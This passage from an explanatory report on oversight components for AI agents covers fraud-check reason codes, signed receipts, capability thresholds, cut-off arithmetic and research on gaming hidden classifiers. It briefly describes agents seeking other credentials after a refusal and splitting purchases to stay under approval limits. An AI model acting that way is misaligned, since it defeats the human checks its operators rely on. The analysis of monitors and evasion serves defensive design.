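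The institutions differ too. EMVCo has recognised laboratories and an approval process for 3-D Secure products, while AARM has no agreed message format yet. EMVCo's terms grant a royalty-free licence to make products that follow its final specifications, but it owns the documents and others may not publish modified versions. The 3-D Secure precedent is good evidence that public messages and private scoring can coexist in a working industry, but much weaker evidence that AI companies will separate the two as easily. It also doesn't show whether issuers catch more fraud because they keep their scoring private.

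### How much of the reason to send

An honest supplier waiting for $4,800 wants to know why the payment is late, and the company's engineer wants to know why the component holds every invoice from a new supplier. But a detailed reason may also show a fraudster what the detector looks for and, over many attempts, help them learn how it behaves.

The main options differ in how much they say and who can read it.

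| Form of reason | Example for the invoice | What it is good for | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category code | "Payee not verified" | Software can act on it, and the supplier knows to send proof of the account | Too coarse to explain many false alarms |
| Free text | "The agent created this supplier two minutes ago from the email with the bill" | A manager can judge the case quickly | Can expose the detector's signals, and other software can't process it reliably |
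| Full reasons held for auditors | The score, the inputs, the rule that matched and the model's version | An auditor can investigate the decision | Of no use to the supplier unless someone can start a review |

Many of 3-D Secure's codes are a sensible compromise. "Expired card" lets an honest customer know exactly what to fix, while "suspected fraud" doesn't reveal what caused the suspicion. Some codes reveal more. Code 04, for exceeding the limit on authentication frequency, at least confirms that such a limit exists.

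Free text travels in a separate field, which PCI Proxy's *Technical details* describes as a message from the issuer to the cardholder. A sample reply in IXOPAY's *3DS transaction statuses* reads "Additional authentication is needed for this transaction". This tells the cardholder what to expect but reveals almost nothing else, so free text does not always reveal more than a code. An explanation written by a language model may sound convincing without reflecting what produced the score, so auditors would also need the inputs and the matched rule.

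For agents, ArdurAI's *Execution Receipt v0.1*, an early specification from a small project, includes optional fields for a public denial reason and an internal denial code. Separating reasons by reader seems right, though two groups of readers may be too few. The manager who approves the payment needs more information than the supplier does, and Errico requires approvers to have the action's full context.

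The agent probably needs the least information. Errico describes agents that respond to a refusal by looking for other credentials when they should report the problem to the user. Any explanation the component returns becomes part of the agent's input, and a detailed one might help the agent find another way to make the payment. A code for "stop" or "wait for more information" should usually be enough.

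Sending so little makes it harder for people with a legitimate complaint to challenge a verdict. If the component has confused the supplier with a fraudulent firm of a similar name, the supplier cannot tell from "suspected fraud" what to correct. Holding the full reasons for auditors solves this only if the supplier can quote a reference number and get someone with access to look at the record. For a $4,800 invoice, a phone call between the two companies may resolve the mistake more cheaply. A formal route matters more when the affected person has no existing relationship with the company, or when the same mistake affects hundreds of people.

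### What the receipt has to contain

Errico requires a signed receipt for every action, including the ones the component denies. The invoice's receipt would record the action, its context, the verdict and the approver. It would also record the permissions that the clerk, the service account and the agent had at that moment, the reason for any deferral and how it ended, and the error if the payment failed. If the component defers the payment, a second receipt must record the final decision or the timeout. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management* (Errico, 2026), a shorter web edition under the name of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets a lower minimum: the action, the decision, the time, the policy context and a link to the agent's identity. Two products that follow different editions of AARM could therefore keep quite different records.

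Even receipts with identical fields may not be portable. A signature covers an exact sequence of bytes, but two programs can write the same receipt differently, for example by changing the order of the fields or writing 4800 as 4800.0. They need a canonical serialisation, a rule that always produces the same bytes for the same receipt. Errico requires one and lists acceptable signature algorithms, but he doesn't name the rule. IETF's *Vaara Receipt* (2026) specifies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme so that outsiders can verify a receipt without access to the system that issued it. 3-D Secure has a comparable feature, an authentication value that lets other parties check the integrity of the result, according to Transform's *3DS 2.x Reference*.

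There is no agreed format yet. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) proposes another format for much the same purpose. The IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) develops technical standards for the internet, but both documents are individual drafts, not standards. A company whose vendors chose different formats would need two verifiers, which brings back the adapter problem on a smaller scale.

A valid signature shows who signed the receipt and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the verdict was right or that the file contains every receipt. Errico recommends a hash chain for the session's context, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain. He leaves chaining for the store of receipts to future research.

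When a scoring model is private, its version number is also an important field, because the vendor can update the model overnight and an auditor may later be unable to tell which version scored the invoice at 0.83. Errico's required fields include the matching policy but no version number for the policy or the model. AgentBoundary, another early specification, records the policy's name and version along with its decision. A vendor could also record a scoring model's name and version without revealing anything about its weights. The receipt can include the raw score too, since Ferrando's design keeps native verdicts for audit while preventing the policy from reading them.

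A complete receipt is useful to an auditor but hard to share with anyone else, because the accumulated context might include the clerk's emails and other suppliers' account details. The company can't black these out for the supplier, because the signature would no longer match. One solution is to sign fingerprints of the sensitive fields and store the fields separately, so that the company can reveal one without revealing the rest. ArdurAI's format already has a field for a fingerprint of an action's result. If a field is short or predictable, such as an account number, the program should add random data before taking the fingerprint. Otherwise, someone could guess the number and check it against the fingerprint.

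## Thresholds and which of them to publish

Many people would use the word "threshold" for the score of 0.5 at which the accounts department sends a payment to a manager, the error rates a buyer demands from a fraud check, and the point at which an AI model becomes dangerous enough to need special protection. It makes more sense to publish some of these than others, so they need separate names.

| Threshold | Example | Who needs to know it | What a reader could do with it |
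|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold: the level of dangerous ability in a model at which stated safeguards become required | The model can help a novice make a known biological weapon | The public, governments and other developers | Check whether the developer added the safeguards it promised |
| Performance threshold: the error rates a component must achieve on a stated test | Detect 95% of fraudulent payments and hold at most 1% of honest ones | Buyers and auditors | Compare products and reject those that fall short |
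| Cut-off: the score at which the verdict changes | Ask a manager at 0.5 | The company that runs the component, and its auditors | Work out how many payments a change would hold, or try to stay just below it |

### Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic

A capability threshold is the "if" part of an if-then commitment. Anthropic built its original 2023 policy on such commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability.

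OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, and the safeguards must then be in place during development too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for each danger separately instead of using general levels. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, the company calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (novel ones).

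| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating them, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain them and to deploy them |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | Lets a well-funded team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred |
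| Automated AI research | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: full automation, for example a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress |

A model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's, even though the two sets look alike. If a model helped novices to make a known weapon but not to use it, it would meet OpenAI's wording but arguably not Anthropic's. If automation tripled the speed of AI research, it would meet Anthropic's threshold of a doubling but not OpenAI's of a fivefold speed-up. "Double" also needs a definition, because progress compounds. Anthropic explains that if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double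 the rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

The fixed baselines are a good idea. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each developer compared a new model with whatever was already on sale, every model might look like a small step beyond the last and never cross the threshold.

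Publishing this wording has already improved it. After readers pointed out unclear language in version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) clarified its threshold for AI research in version 3.1. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates to the thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so anyone comparing two models' ratings needs to check which version applied to each.

Published thresholds also let outsiders check whether a developer keeps its commitments. In *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on 7 August that a model called Astra might have Critical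 abilities in cybersecurity. That post, dated 18 August, still describes the update as future work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, described the new safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development, so the threshold had some effect. But a reader of all three documents can fairly ask what standard the new safeguards had to meet and when OpenAI wrote it down.

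The rating can also inform customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released that model in November only to a small group of vetted customers. Attackers can use the same rating to identify which models are worth stealing, but they would probably have guessed that about a product built to find security flaws.

Developers mostly keep private the test scores they use to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI gives its automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal group of company leaders then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI's framework doesn't include these scores, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will be decisive. There are decent reasons not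 to publish such details. A test of knowledge about weapons can itself contain dangerous information, and a published pass mark might tempt a developer to stop training just short of it. But without these details, outsiders have to trust the developer's judgment about whether a model has reached a threshold.

One remedy is a margin of safety. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A model slightly below the threshold then gets the same safeguards as one slightly above it.

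A model's level of ability may also matter less on its own than it used to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Each review assesses whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and for what it can access, so the same model may need different safeguards at different stages.

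### What developers must publish and may redact

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess capability thresholds. They may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to be close to the Californian law. It also requires developers to publish a framework and allows them to redact it.

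The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and give their full framework to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and leave out material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

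*Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's published framework under the Californian law and its public summary under the European code. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, its Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical levels of *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. But it defines the harm at stake much more broadly, covering a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because it believes monitoring after release may work better.

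The developers have their own redaction rules. OpenAI may redact or summarise its results to protect intellectual property or safety, and Anthropic withholds sensitive details about, for example, its training methods and the organisations it works with. A company could cite intellectual property to withhold almost any test result. California's requirement that developers describe what is missing is a useful check on this. If a developer marks where it removed a test score, a legislator or auditor knows to ask for it, whereas a summary that leaves the score out without saying so gives no hint that it exists.

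None of these laws and codes sets error rates for a fraud check or requires a company to publish its cut-offs. SB 53 applies to developers of very large models, so most vendors of safety components fall outside it. For these vendors, disclosure depends on buyers, auditors and whatever standard the industry agrees on.

### Why one cut-off cannot suit everyone

Suppose a scoring model returns a calibrated probability p that an action is harmful, and the component can either block the action or allow it. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless action (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of allowing a harmful one (a false negative). Blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, because the action is harmless with probability 1 − p. Allowing it costs p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as good when

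(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off probability of harm is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The component should block even an action that is 99% likely to be harmless, because 99 wrong blocks are no worse than one missed harm.

The costs differ greatly between actions, even within one company. The figures in this table are invented, but the proportions seem realistic.

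| Action | Cost of a wrong block | Cost of a missed harm | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a meeting invitation | $5 | $20 | 0.2 |
| Pay the $4,800 invoice | $240 | $4,800 | 0.048 |
| Delete a customer database | $500 | $2,000,000 | 0.00025 |

If a standard fixed the cut-off at 0.05 for everyone, a deletion with a 2% chance of being harmful would go ahead, at an expected cost of $40,000, although blocking it would have cost about $490. The component would also block invitations with a 10% chance of being harmful, and the company would lose more from the missed meetings than it saved. Delay can also be harmful. If a hospital's component wrongly holds an urgent order for medicine, the patient may suffer as much as from a wrong order that gets through, which puts the cut-off near 0.5.

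The rule needs a calibrated score, and calibration is hard to check at the bottom of the table. At a probability of 0.00025, only one action in 4,000 should be harmful, and few companies delete databases often enough to check this. Always requiring approval is more sensible there.

A third option is to ask a person. If a review costs C_R and the reviewer is always right, the company should ask when p is at least C_R / C_FN and refuse outright when p is at least 1 − C_R / C_FP. If a review costs $24, the component should send the invoice to a manager when p is at least 0.005 and refuse it when p is at least 0.9. The company's upper cut-off of 0.9 is therefore right on these figures, but its lower cut-off of 0.5 would make sense only if each review cost $2,400.

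In the company's defence, a manager can review only so many payments carefully. With 20 frauds a month and calibrated scores, as many as 4,000 payments a month could score 0.005 or more, because 4,000 × 0.005 = 20. Errico cites research in which reviewers facing too many requests approve them without thinking carefully, so the last thousand reviews would make the others worse. The best cut-off is probably between 0.005 and 0.5, and the company can find it only by trying different values on its own payments.

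A cut-off also reflects a value judgement. If a component blocks at a score of t and the score is calibrated, its owner is acting as if a missed harm is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrong block. At 0.5 the two errors are equally bad, and at 0.01 a missed harm is 99 times as bad. This matters when other people bear the harm. A company that leaks its customers' data may lose less than the customers do, and it might choose a cut-off based on its own losses. An auditor who can see the cut-off can ask whether it did.

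Risk can vary as much between users as between actions. When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests. The same request can be more likely to lead to harm when it comes from one person than from another. If a scoring model receives only the text of the request, a stricter cut-off for the riskier account makes up for the missing information about the user.

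Customers therefore need to set their own cut-offs, and a standard should not prescribe them. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, leaves thresholds to the organisation and wants every control to have a named, accountable owner.

### Performance thresholds when harm is rare

Suppose a vendor promises that its component detects 95% of harmful actions and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A customer's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The component catches 95 of the harmful actions, but it also stops 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are correct. At three minutes per alarm, people would spend about 500 hours reviewing alarms to find 95 harmful actions.

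The vendor may have honestly measured a much higher share of correct alarms in its own test. If half of the actions in that test were harmful, the same component would have produced 475,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones per million actions, so 99% of its alarms would have been correct. The difference comes entirely from the proportion of harmful actions that the component receives. A claim such as "99% of our alarms are correct" is therefore nearly useless unless the vendor also states that proportion.

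Koch asks for precision (the share of alarms that are correct), recall (the share of harmful actions detected) and the harmless actions that a control blocks. A useful performance threshold needs at least these three measures, all taken at the same cut-off. Otherwise a vendor could report its detection rate at a low cut-off and its false alarms at a high one, and no customer could get both results at once.

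A published error rate also needs a stated unit, such as actions or sessions. A false-alarm rate of 1% per action sounds low, but an agent that takes 50 actions in a session has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). A customer who cares about interrupted sessions needs a rate per session. A detection rate also leaves out severity. If a component caught 95 harmful actions that were $100 mistakes and missed five that were transfers of $1 million, a detection rate of 95% would be a poor description of its value.

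A complete threshold for the accounts department might require the component to detect at least 95% of frauds and hold no more than 0.1% of honest payments, both at the same stated cut-off, on a named version of a public test in which one payment in 500 is fraudulent. It would also require a separate count of timeouts and deferrals. The threshold should give the number of test cases, because 95 detections out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%. In a month with 10,000 payments, 20 of them fraudulent, a component that just met this threshold would catch 19 frauds and hold about 10 honest payments. A component that held 1% of honest payments would hold about 100.

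A vendor can publish all of this without revealing how its scoring model works. Outsiders would still need a way to verify the figures, and vendors may tune their products to a public test. But a buyer who knows the promised error rates can at least work out their consequences before signing a contract.

Developers currently publish less than this. OpenAI requires an "efficacy threshold" for each of its safeguards, which is a performance threshold, but *Preparedness Framework* gives no values. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, but it states no pass mark. The company also warns that its checks may stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it gives no rate, so customers can't estimate how often that would happen.

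A second check can make a component with too many false alarms usable. If another scoring model with the same error rates checks the 10,094 alarms, about 90 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the final alarms are right. But the two models together detect 90% of the harmful actions instead of 95%. These figures also depend on the models' mistakes being unrelated, which is optimistic if both vendors trained on similar data.

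OpenAI monitors its own models in a similar way. Lightweight detectors check every token (a fragment of text) that a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing. By the cost rule, the first cut-off can be very low, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some computing. The last stage is strict because an alarm there can halt work. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that it covers. A performance threshold for such a system should apply to the whole sequence, since the first detector's false alarms look bad in isolation but matter little.

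### Staying just below a public limit

The usual objection to publishing a limit is that people will stay just below it. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The figure is public, and for decades some customers have split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid the report.

The US government responded by keeping the number public and making evasion harder. Banks must combine a customer's cash transactions in a single day when they know of them, so two deposits of $6,000 count as $12,000. In 1986 Congress made structuring, which means splitting transactions to avoid the report, a crime even if the money is legal. Banks must also report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and they may not tell the customer. The clear public rule operates alongside confidential reports that rely on judgment.

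This can harm honest people. A shopkeeper may deposit $9,000 at a time because an insurance policy covers no more than that, or because someone once suggested doing so to avoid paperwork. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that investigators had enforced the structuring law primarily against people whose money came from legal sources. Being close to a limit is evidence of evasion, but it can easily be weak evidence.

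The same is true of the $4,800 invoice. Koch gives the example of a purchasing agent that needs human approval above €5,000. Suppose the accounts department has a similar limit of $5,000 and fraudsters have heard about it, so that perhaps 40% of fraudulent invoices fall between $4,500 and $5,000, compared with 2% of honest ones. In a month with 20 frauds among 10,000 payments, that range contains 8 fraudulent invoices and about 200 honest ones. An invoice in that range is nearly 20 times as likely to be fraudulent as an average one, but it is still about 96% likely to be honest. By the cost rule it is worth a $24 review, but refusing it outright would be a mistake.

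The company could hide the limit instead. Employees would then find it harder to plan purchases, and they would gradually learn the limit anyway by seeing which invoices came back for approval. The next section considers whether secrecy works better for the scoring model itself.

It could also vary the limit. If the component draws a new limit between $4,000 and $6,000 for each invoice, a $4,800 invoice has a 40% chance of review. The company can publish the range, since only the individual draw has to be secret. A fraudster can still stay below $4,000, but then needs more invoices to steal the same amount. However, two identical invoices may get different treatment, which an honest supplier could reasonably find unfair.

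Cumulative limits deal most directly with splitting. If the limit applies to everything a supplier receives in 30 days, the second $4,800 invoice brings the total to $9,600 and goes to a manager. The component must therefore keep records across sessions, whereas the context that Errico defines accumulates over one interaction. It must also detect when two supplier records belong to the same person, much as a bank has to connect deposits made through different people.

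Random review works even if the company never connects the records. If managers check 10% of the payments below the limit, a fraudster who sends ten invoices has a 65% chance of having at least one reviewed (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The reviews also show how much fraud there is among payments the component would have allowed. The company needs that figure to calibrate scores and estimate detection rates, and it can't get it by reviewing alarms alone. At $24 each, checking 10% of 9,000 small payments would cost $21,600 a month, so a company that loses less than that to small frauds should choose a lower rate.

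These measures matter more for agents than for bank customers, because the threat of prosecution is a weaker deterrent. A fraudster in another country who uses a disposable account has little to fear from an American court, and the threat does not deter an agent that splits a purchase in two to get around a limit.

The objection is strongest for limits on something that people can see and control, such as the amount of an invoice. It is weaker for a cut-off on a private score, because a fraudster who learns that the company consults a manager at a score of 0.5 still doesn't know whether the invoice will score 0.4 or 0.6. The cut-off becomes useful to someone who can also see scores, or who can test many invoices and observe the verdicts. But publishing it wouldn't help honest outsiders much either, since they can't see the scores and other companies need different cut-offs.

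For cut-offs, then, the proposal to publish thresholds goes further than it needs to. Errico's rule on deferrals is a better model. It requires the conditions for deferring an action to be documented and auditable, which can be done without publishing them. The accounts department could show its auditor the exact confidence level below which the component defers, along with the date and reason for every change, and tell suppliers only that a payment may wait while the company checks missing information.

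## Whether hiding the scoring model prevents gaming

Employees can find a hidden spending limit by watching which invoices come back for approval. A scoring model is harder to work out because it may combine dozens of signals and outsiders see neither the signals nor their weights. Vendors can therefore argue that keeping the model private protects it against gaming. Gaming a detector means getting a better result by changing what it measures without changing what it is meant to detect. For example, a fraudster might try to pass the fraud check by rewriting an email to sound less urgent while still seeking the $4,800.

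A detector sometimes works better when people know its scoring rule, because honest people also adapt to it. The argument for hiding the rule is that people who know it can adapt to it, and secrecy denies them that knowledge. Both premises are partly true, but they show that secrecy improves detection only if the detector gains nothing when people know the rule.

### What people do when they know the rule

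*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) provides good evidence that people adapt, from a field experiment in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their smartphones and predicted facts about each owner from the pattern of calls and texts. In some weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the prediction rule. With standard models, disclosing the rule reduced predictive performance by 23% on average.

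A second kind of model, which allowed for gaming in advance, lost only about 8%. To build it, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time and measured how much they changed it. Outgoing texts were easy to manipulate. Incoming calls were harder, presumably because somebody else has to make them. The second model relied less on the behaviours that were easy to manipulate, and a fraud check could do the same. A fraudster can reword an email for free, but two years of genuine deliveries would be very expensive to fake, so a check that relies on delivery history would be weakened less if its rule became public.

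The exact percentages may not apply to fraud detection. Some of the models in Kenya were weak to begin with (phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income), and a fraudster has more at stake than a participant in a study. But the experiment supports the first premise of the argument for secrecy, and it suggests that much of the damage from disclosure comes from relying on signals that are easy to fake.

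### Why a detector is not a cipher

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Cryptographers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle. They publish their algorithms, let other experts attack them for years, and keep only the keys secret. This seems at first to be a good reason to publish scoring models too.

The principle works for ciphers because nobody can guess a modern key and a leaked one is easy to replace. The key is a random number, often 128 bits long, and a guess that is almost right reveals nothing. If it leaks, its owner can generate another in a moment, and the old one won't decrypt new messages.

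A scoring model has no such key. Its secret is a large set of trained weights, and a new version may take weeks to train and test. The vendor will probably train it on much the same data, so it is likely to share many of the old version's weaknesses. An attacker also learns a little about the model from each verdict. Even a good detector makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, and somebody with a copy can search for those mistakes in private.

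Publishing a detector therefore has a drawback that publishing a cipher does not, and Kerckhoffs's principle alone doesn't show that vendors should accept it. But the principle does imply that security should not depend on a secret that is slow to replace, and a scoring model is such a secret. Vendors can reduce this risk by confining the necessary secrecy, as far as possible, to small parts that are easy to change, such as the random choice of which payments a manager will review.

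### A cut-off of 0.6 and a disguise worth 0.2

Suppose a detector blocks invoices with a suspicion score of 0.6 or more, where the score is not a probability. A fraudster can disguise an invoice well enough to lower its score by up to 0.2. If the cut-off is public, every fraudulent invoice that starts between 0.6 and just under 0.8 gets through. The company can lower the cut-off to 0.4, so that no invoice starting at 0.6 or above can get below it. This catches those frauds again, but it also blocks honest invoices that score from 0.4 to just under 0.6.

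Suppose the month's 10,000 payments include 20 frauds. Before any disguise, 9 of them score 0.8 or more, 8 score from 0.6 to just under 0.8, 2 score from 0.4 to just under 0.6, and 1 scores lower. Among the honest payments, 20 score 0.6 or more and 100 score from 0.4 to just under 0.6. Honest suppliers may also be able to lower their scores by 0.2, for instance by sending proof that they own the account.

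| Cut-off | Who adapts to it | Frauds caught | Honest payments blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Nobody | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.6 | Fraudsters only | 9 | 20 | 31 |
| 0.4 | Nobody | 19 | 120 | 121 |
| 0.4 | Fraudsters only | 17 | 120 | 123 |
| 0.4 | Fraudsters and honest suppliers | 17 | 20 | 23 |

If it stays secret, a cut-off of 0.6 gives the same accuracy as a public cut-off of 0.4 to which everybody adapts. The secret cut-off is then the better choice because it spares 100 honest suppliers the trouble of sending documents. But if fraudsters discover it, the company misses eight more frauds, which would cost it $38,400 at $4,800 each.

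The most errors occur when the cut-off is 0.4 and only the fraudsters know it. Secrecy could easily create this situation, because a professional fraudster sends many invoices to many companies and can compare the results, while a plumber who sends one invoice a month has little chance to learn anything.

Now suppose the fraudsters know only that the cut-off is either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. Disguising a fraudulent invoice can lower its score from 0.7 to 0.5, which passes only if the cut-off is 0.6. The disguise is then worth $2,400 on average instead of $4,800. If it costs $3,000, a fraudster would pay for it when the cut-off is known to be 0.6, but not when the cut-off is uncertain.

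If the company always uses 0.6, this uncertainty lasts only until someone tries the disguise and succeeds. The company can maintain it by drawing a new cut-off at random for each payment, as it could with its spending limit. When a disguise costs $3,000, no fraudster will use one, and the company catches about 18 frauds and blocks about 70 honest payments. That is better on both counts than a fixed public cut-off of 0.4 to which only fraudsters adapt. If a disguise costs just $50, every fraudster it could help will use it. The company then catches 13 frauds and blocks 70 honest payments, which is the average of the results from the two fixed cut-offs. Uncertainty helps by making gaming a worse investment, so it does little when gaming is nearly free.

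### The game between Jury and Contestant

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which gives each case the label 1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant can then change a case from x to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

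Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant changes a case only if the change wins acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury sees only the altered case, Δ(x), and wants its decision f(Δ(x)) to match the original case's true label, h(x), as often as possible. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes. The number predicts success, but parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

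Jury's best reply is similar to moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.4. It works out how far people can afford to move and sets the bar to match. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to do this when the cost has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

which covers cases like the price of extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even a good approximation is computationally intractable under a standard assumption. They also tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a small amount of gaming. Spammers do face real costs, since a message loses its purpose if its author removes the malicious link.

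The paper calls secrecy "not a robust solution" to gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer how a classifier works from its decisions. But it says secrecy may be necessary for good performance in some cases. The paper's method requires Jury to know how much effort or money gaming takes, and for many attacks on safety components nobody knows this.

### When hiding the rule makes a detector worse

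A cautious firm might take both precautions, raising the bar to allow for gaming and keeping the rule secret as well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call such a firm optimistic and show that the two precautions can interfere with each other. People who can't see the classifier f form an estimate of it, f̂, from whatever decisions they have observed, and they respond to the estimate. The firm's error is then

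err(f, f̂) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ_f̂(x))]

where Δ_f̂ is the best response to f̂. The price of opacity is the extra error that results from hiding the rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If this is positive, the firm would be more accurate if it published its rule.

To find out when that happens, Ghalme and colleagues define the enlargement set E. It contains every case on which the firm's decision differs depending on whether people respond to f or to f̂. They prove that every case in E would win acceptance under a public rule and suffers rejection under a secret one. They also prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever

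P(E) > 2 × err(f, f)

Secrecy turns a right decision into a wrong one in part of E, called E⁺, and a wrong decision into a right one in the rest, called E⁻. The price of opacity is P(E⁺) − P(E⁻), which equals P(E) − 2P(E⁻). Every case in E⁻ is an error under the public rule, so P(E⁻) can't exceed err(f, f), and the price of opacity is at least P(E) − 2 × err(f, f).

The company's figures meet this condition. When the cut-off of 0.4 is public and everyone adapts, the company makes 23 errors. When it hides the cut-off and nobody adapts, its verdict changes on 102 payments, well over twice 23. It blocks 100 more honest payments and catches 2 more frauds, so the price of opacity is 98 extra errors.

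A company that trusted its secrecy completely would leave the cut-off at 0.6 and avoid this loss. The theorem applies to companies that don't know what outsiders believe, as is usual when a rule is secret. Ghalme and colleagues show that if a firm can predict how people will respond to its hidden rule, it can design the rule accordingly, and the special difficulty disappears.

An experiment with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, an online lending platform, estimated how much hiding the scoring rule increases its error rate. The applicants' details were real, but their responses were simulated. Each applicant saw a sample of other applications and their outcomes, estimated the rule, and changed details such as credit card use to win approval. With small samples, hiding the rule increased the error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, far more than a real borrower is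 likely to see, the increase was still about 4 points. In a simpler simulation with one feature, it stayed near 30 points even though the applicants had learned the rule almost exactly. Applicants change their details only as much as they think they must, so a tiny error in estimating the cutoff can leave them just short of it.

Secrecy also affected people unequally. One simulated borrower qualified on her true details, but nearly everyone she knew on the platform had failed to get a loan, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details to fit it, and was refused. Ghalme and colleagues found that such mistakes affect people with few connections most. They also note that the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that secrecy improves accuracy.

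How much of this applies to safety components depends on whether honest users need to adapt. Most suppliers will never think about the fraud check, but a security engineer whose legitimate requests keep getting blocked would supply proof of authorisation if she knew it would help.

### Rules that people learn late

Companies also change their rules, and people may know last year's rule better than this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study a decision-maker who judges people one at a time and learns from mistakes. People can't see the current rule, and respond instead to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The most recent of these has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, then γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1.

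These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of past rules that people remember. It is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. When the decision-maker switches to a better rule, people keep responding to the old ones for a while. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, the new rule needs seven rounds to outweigh the old ones combined. Until then, qualified people may keep making changes that only the old rules rewarded and be rejected under the new one.

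The other factor, k_in, is the largest number of original cases that can end up looking the same. If k_in is 5, a decision-maker who wrongly rejects a case may have five possible originals to consider, and so learns less from the mistake.

When the rule is public, the best guarantee on the total number of mistakes is proportional to k_out × d. Here k_out is the largest number of appearances that a single case can take on, and d measures how complex the set of possible rules is. When the rule is hidden, Shao and colleagues prove a guarantee proportional to

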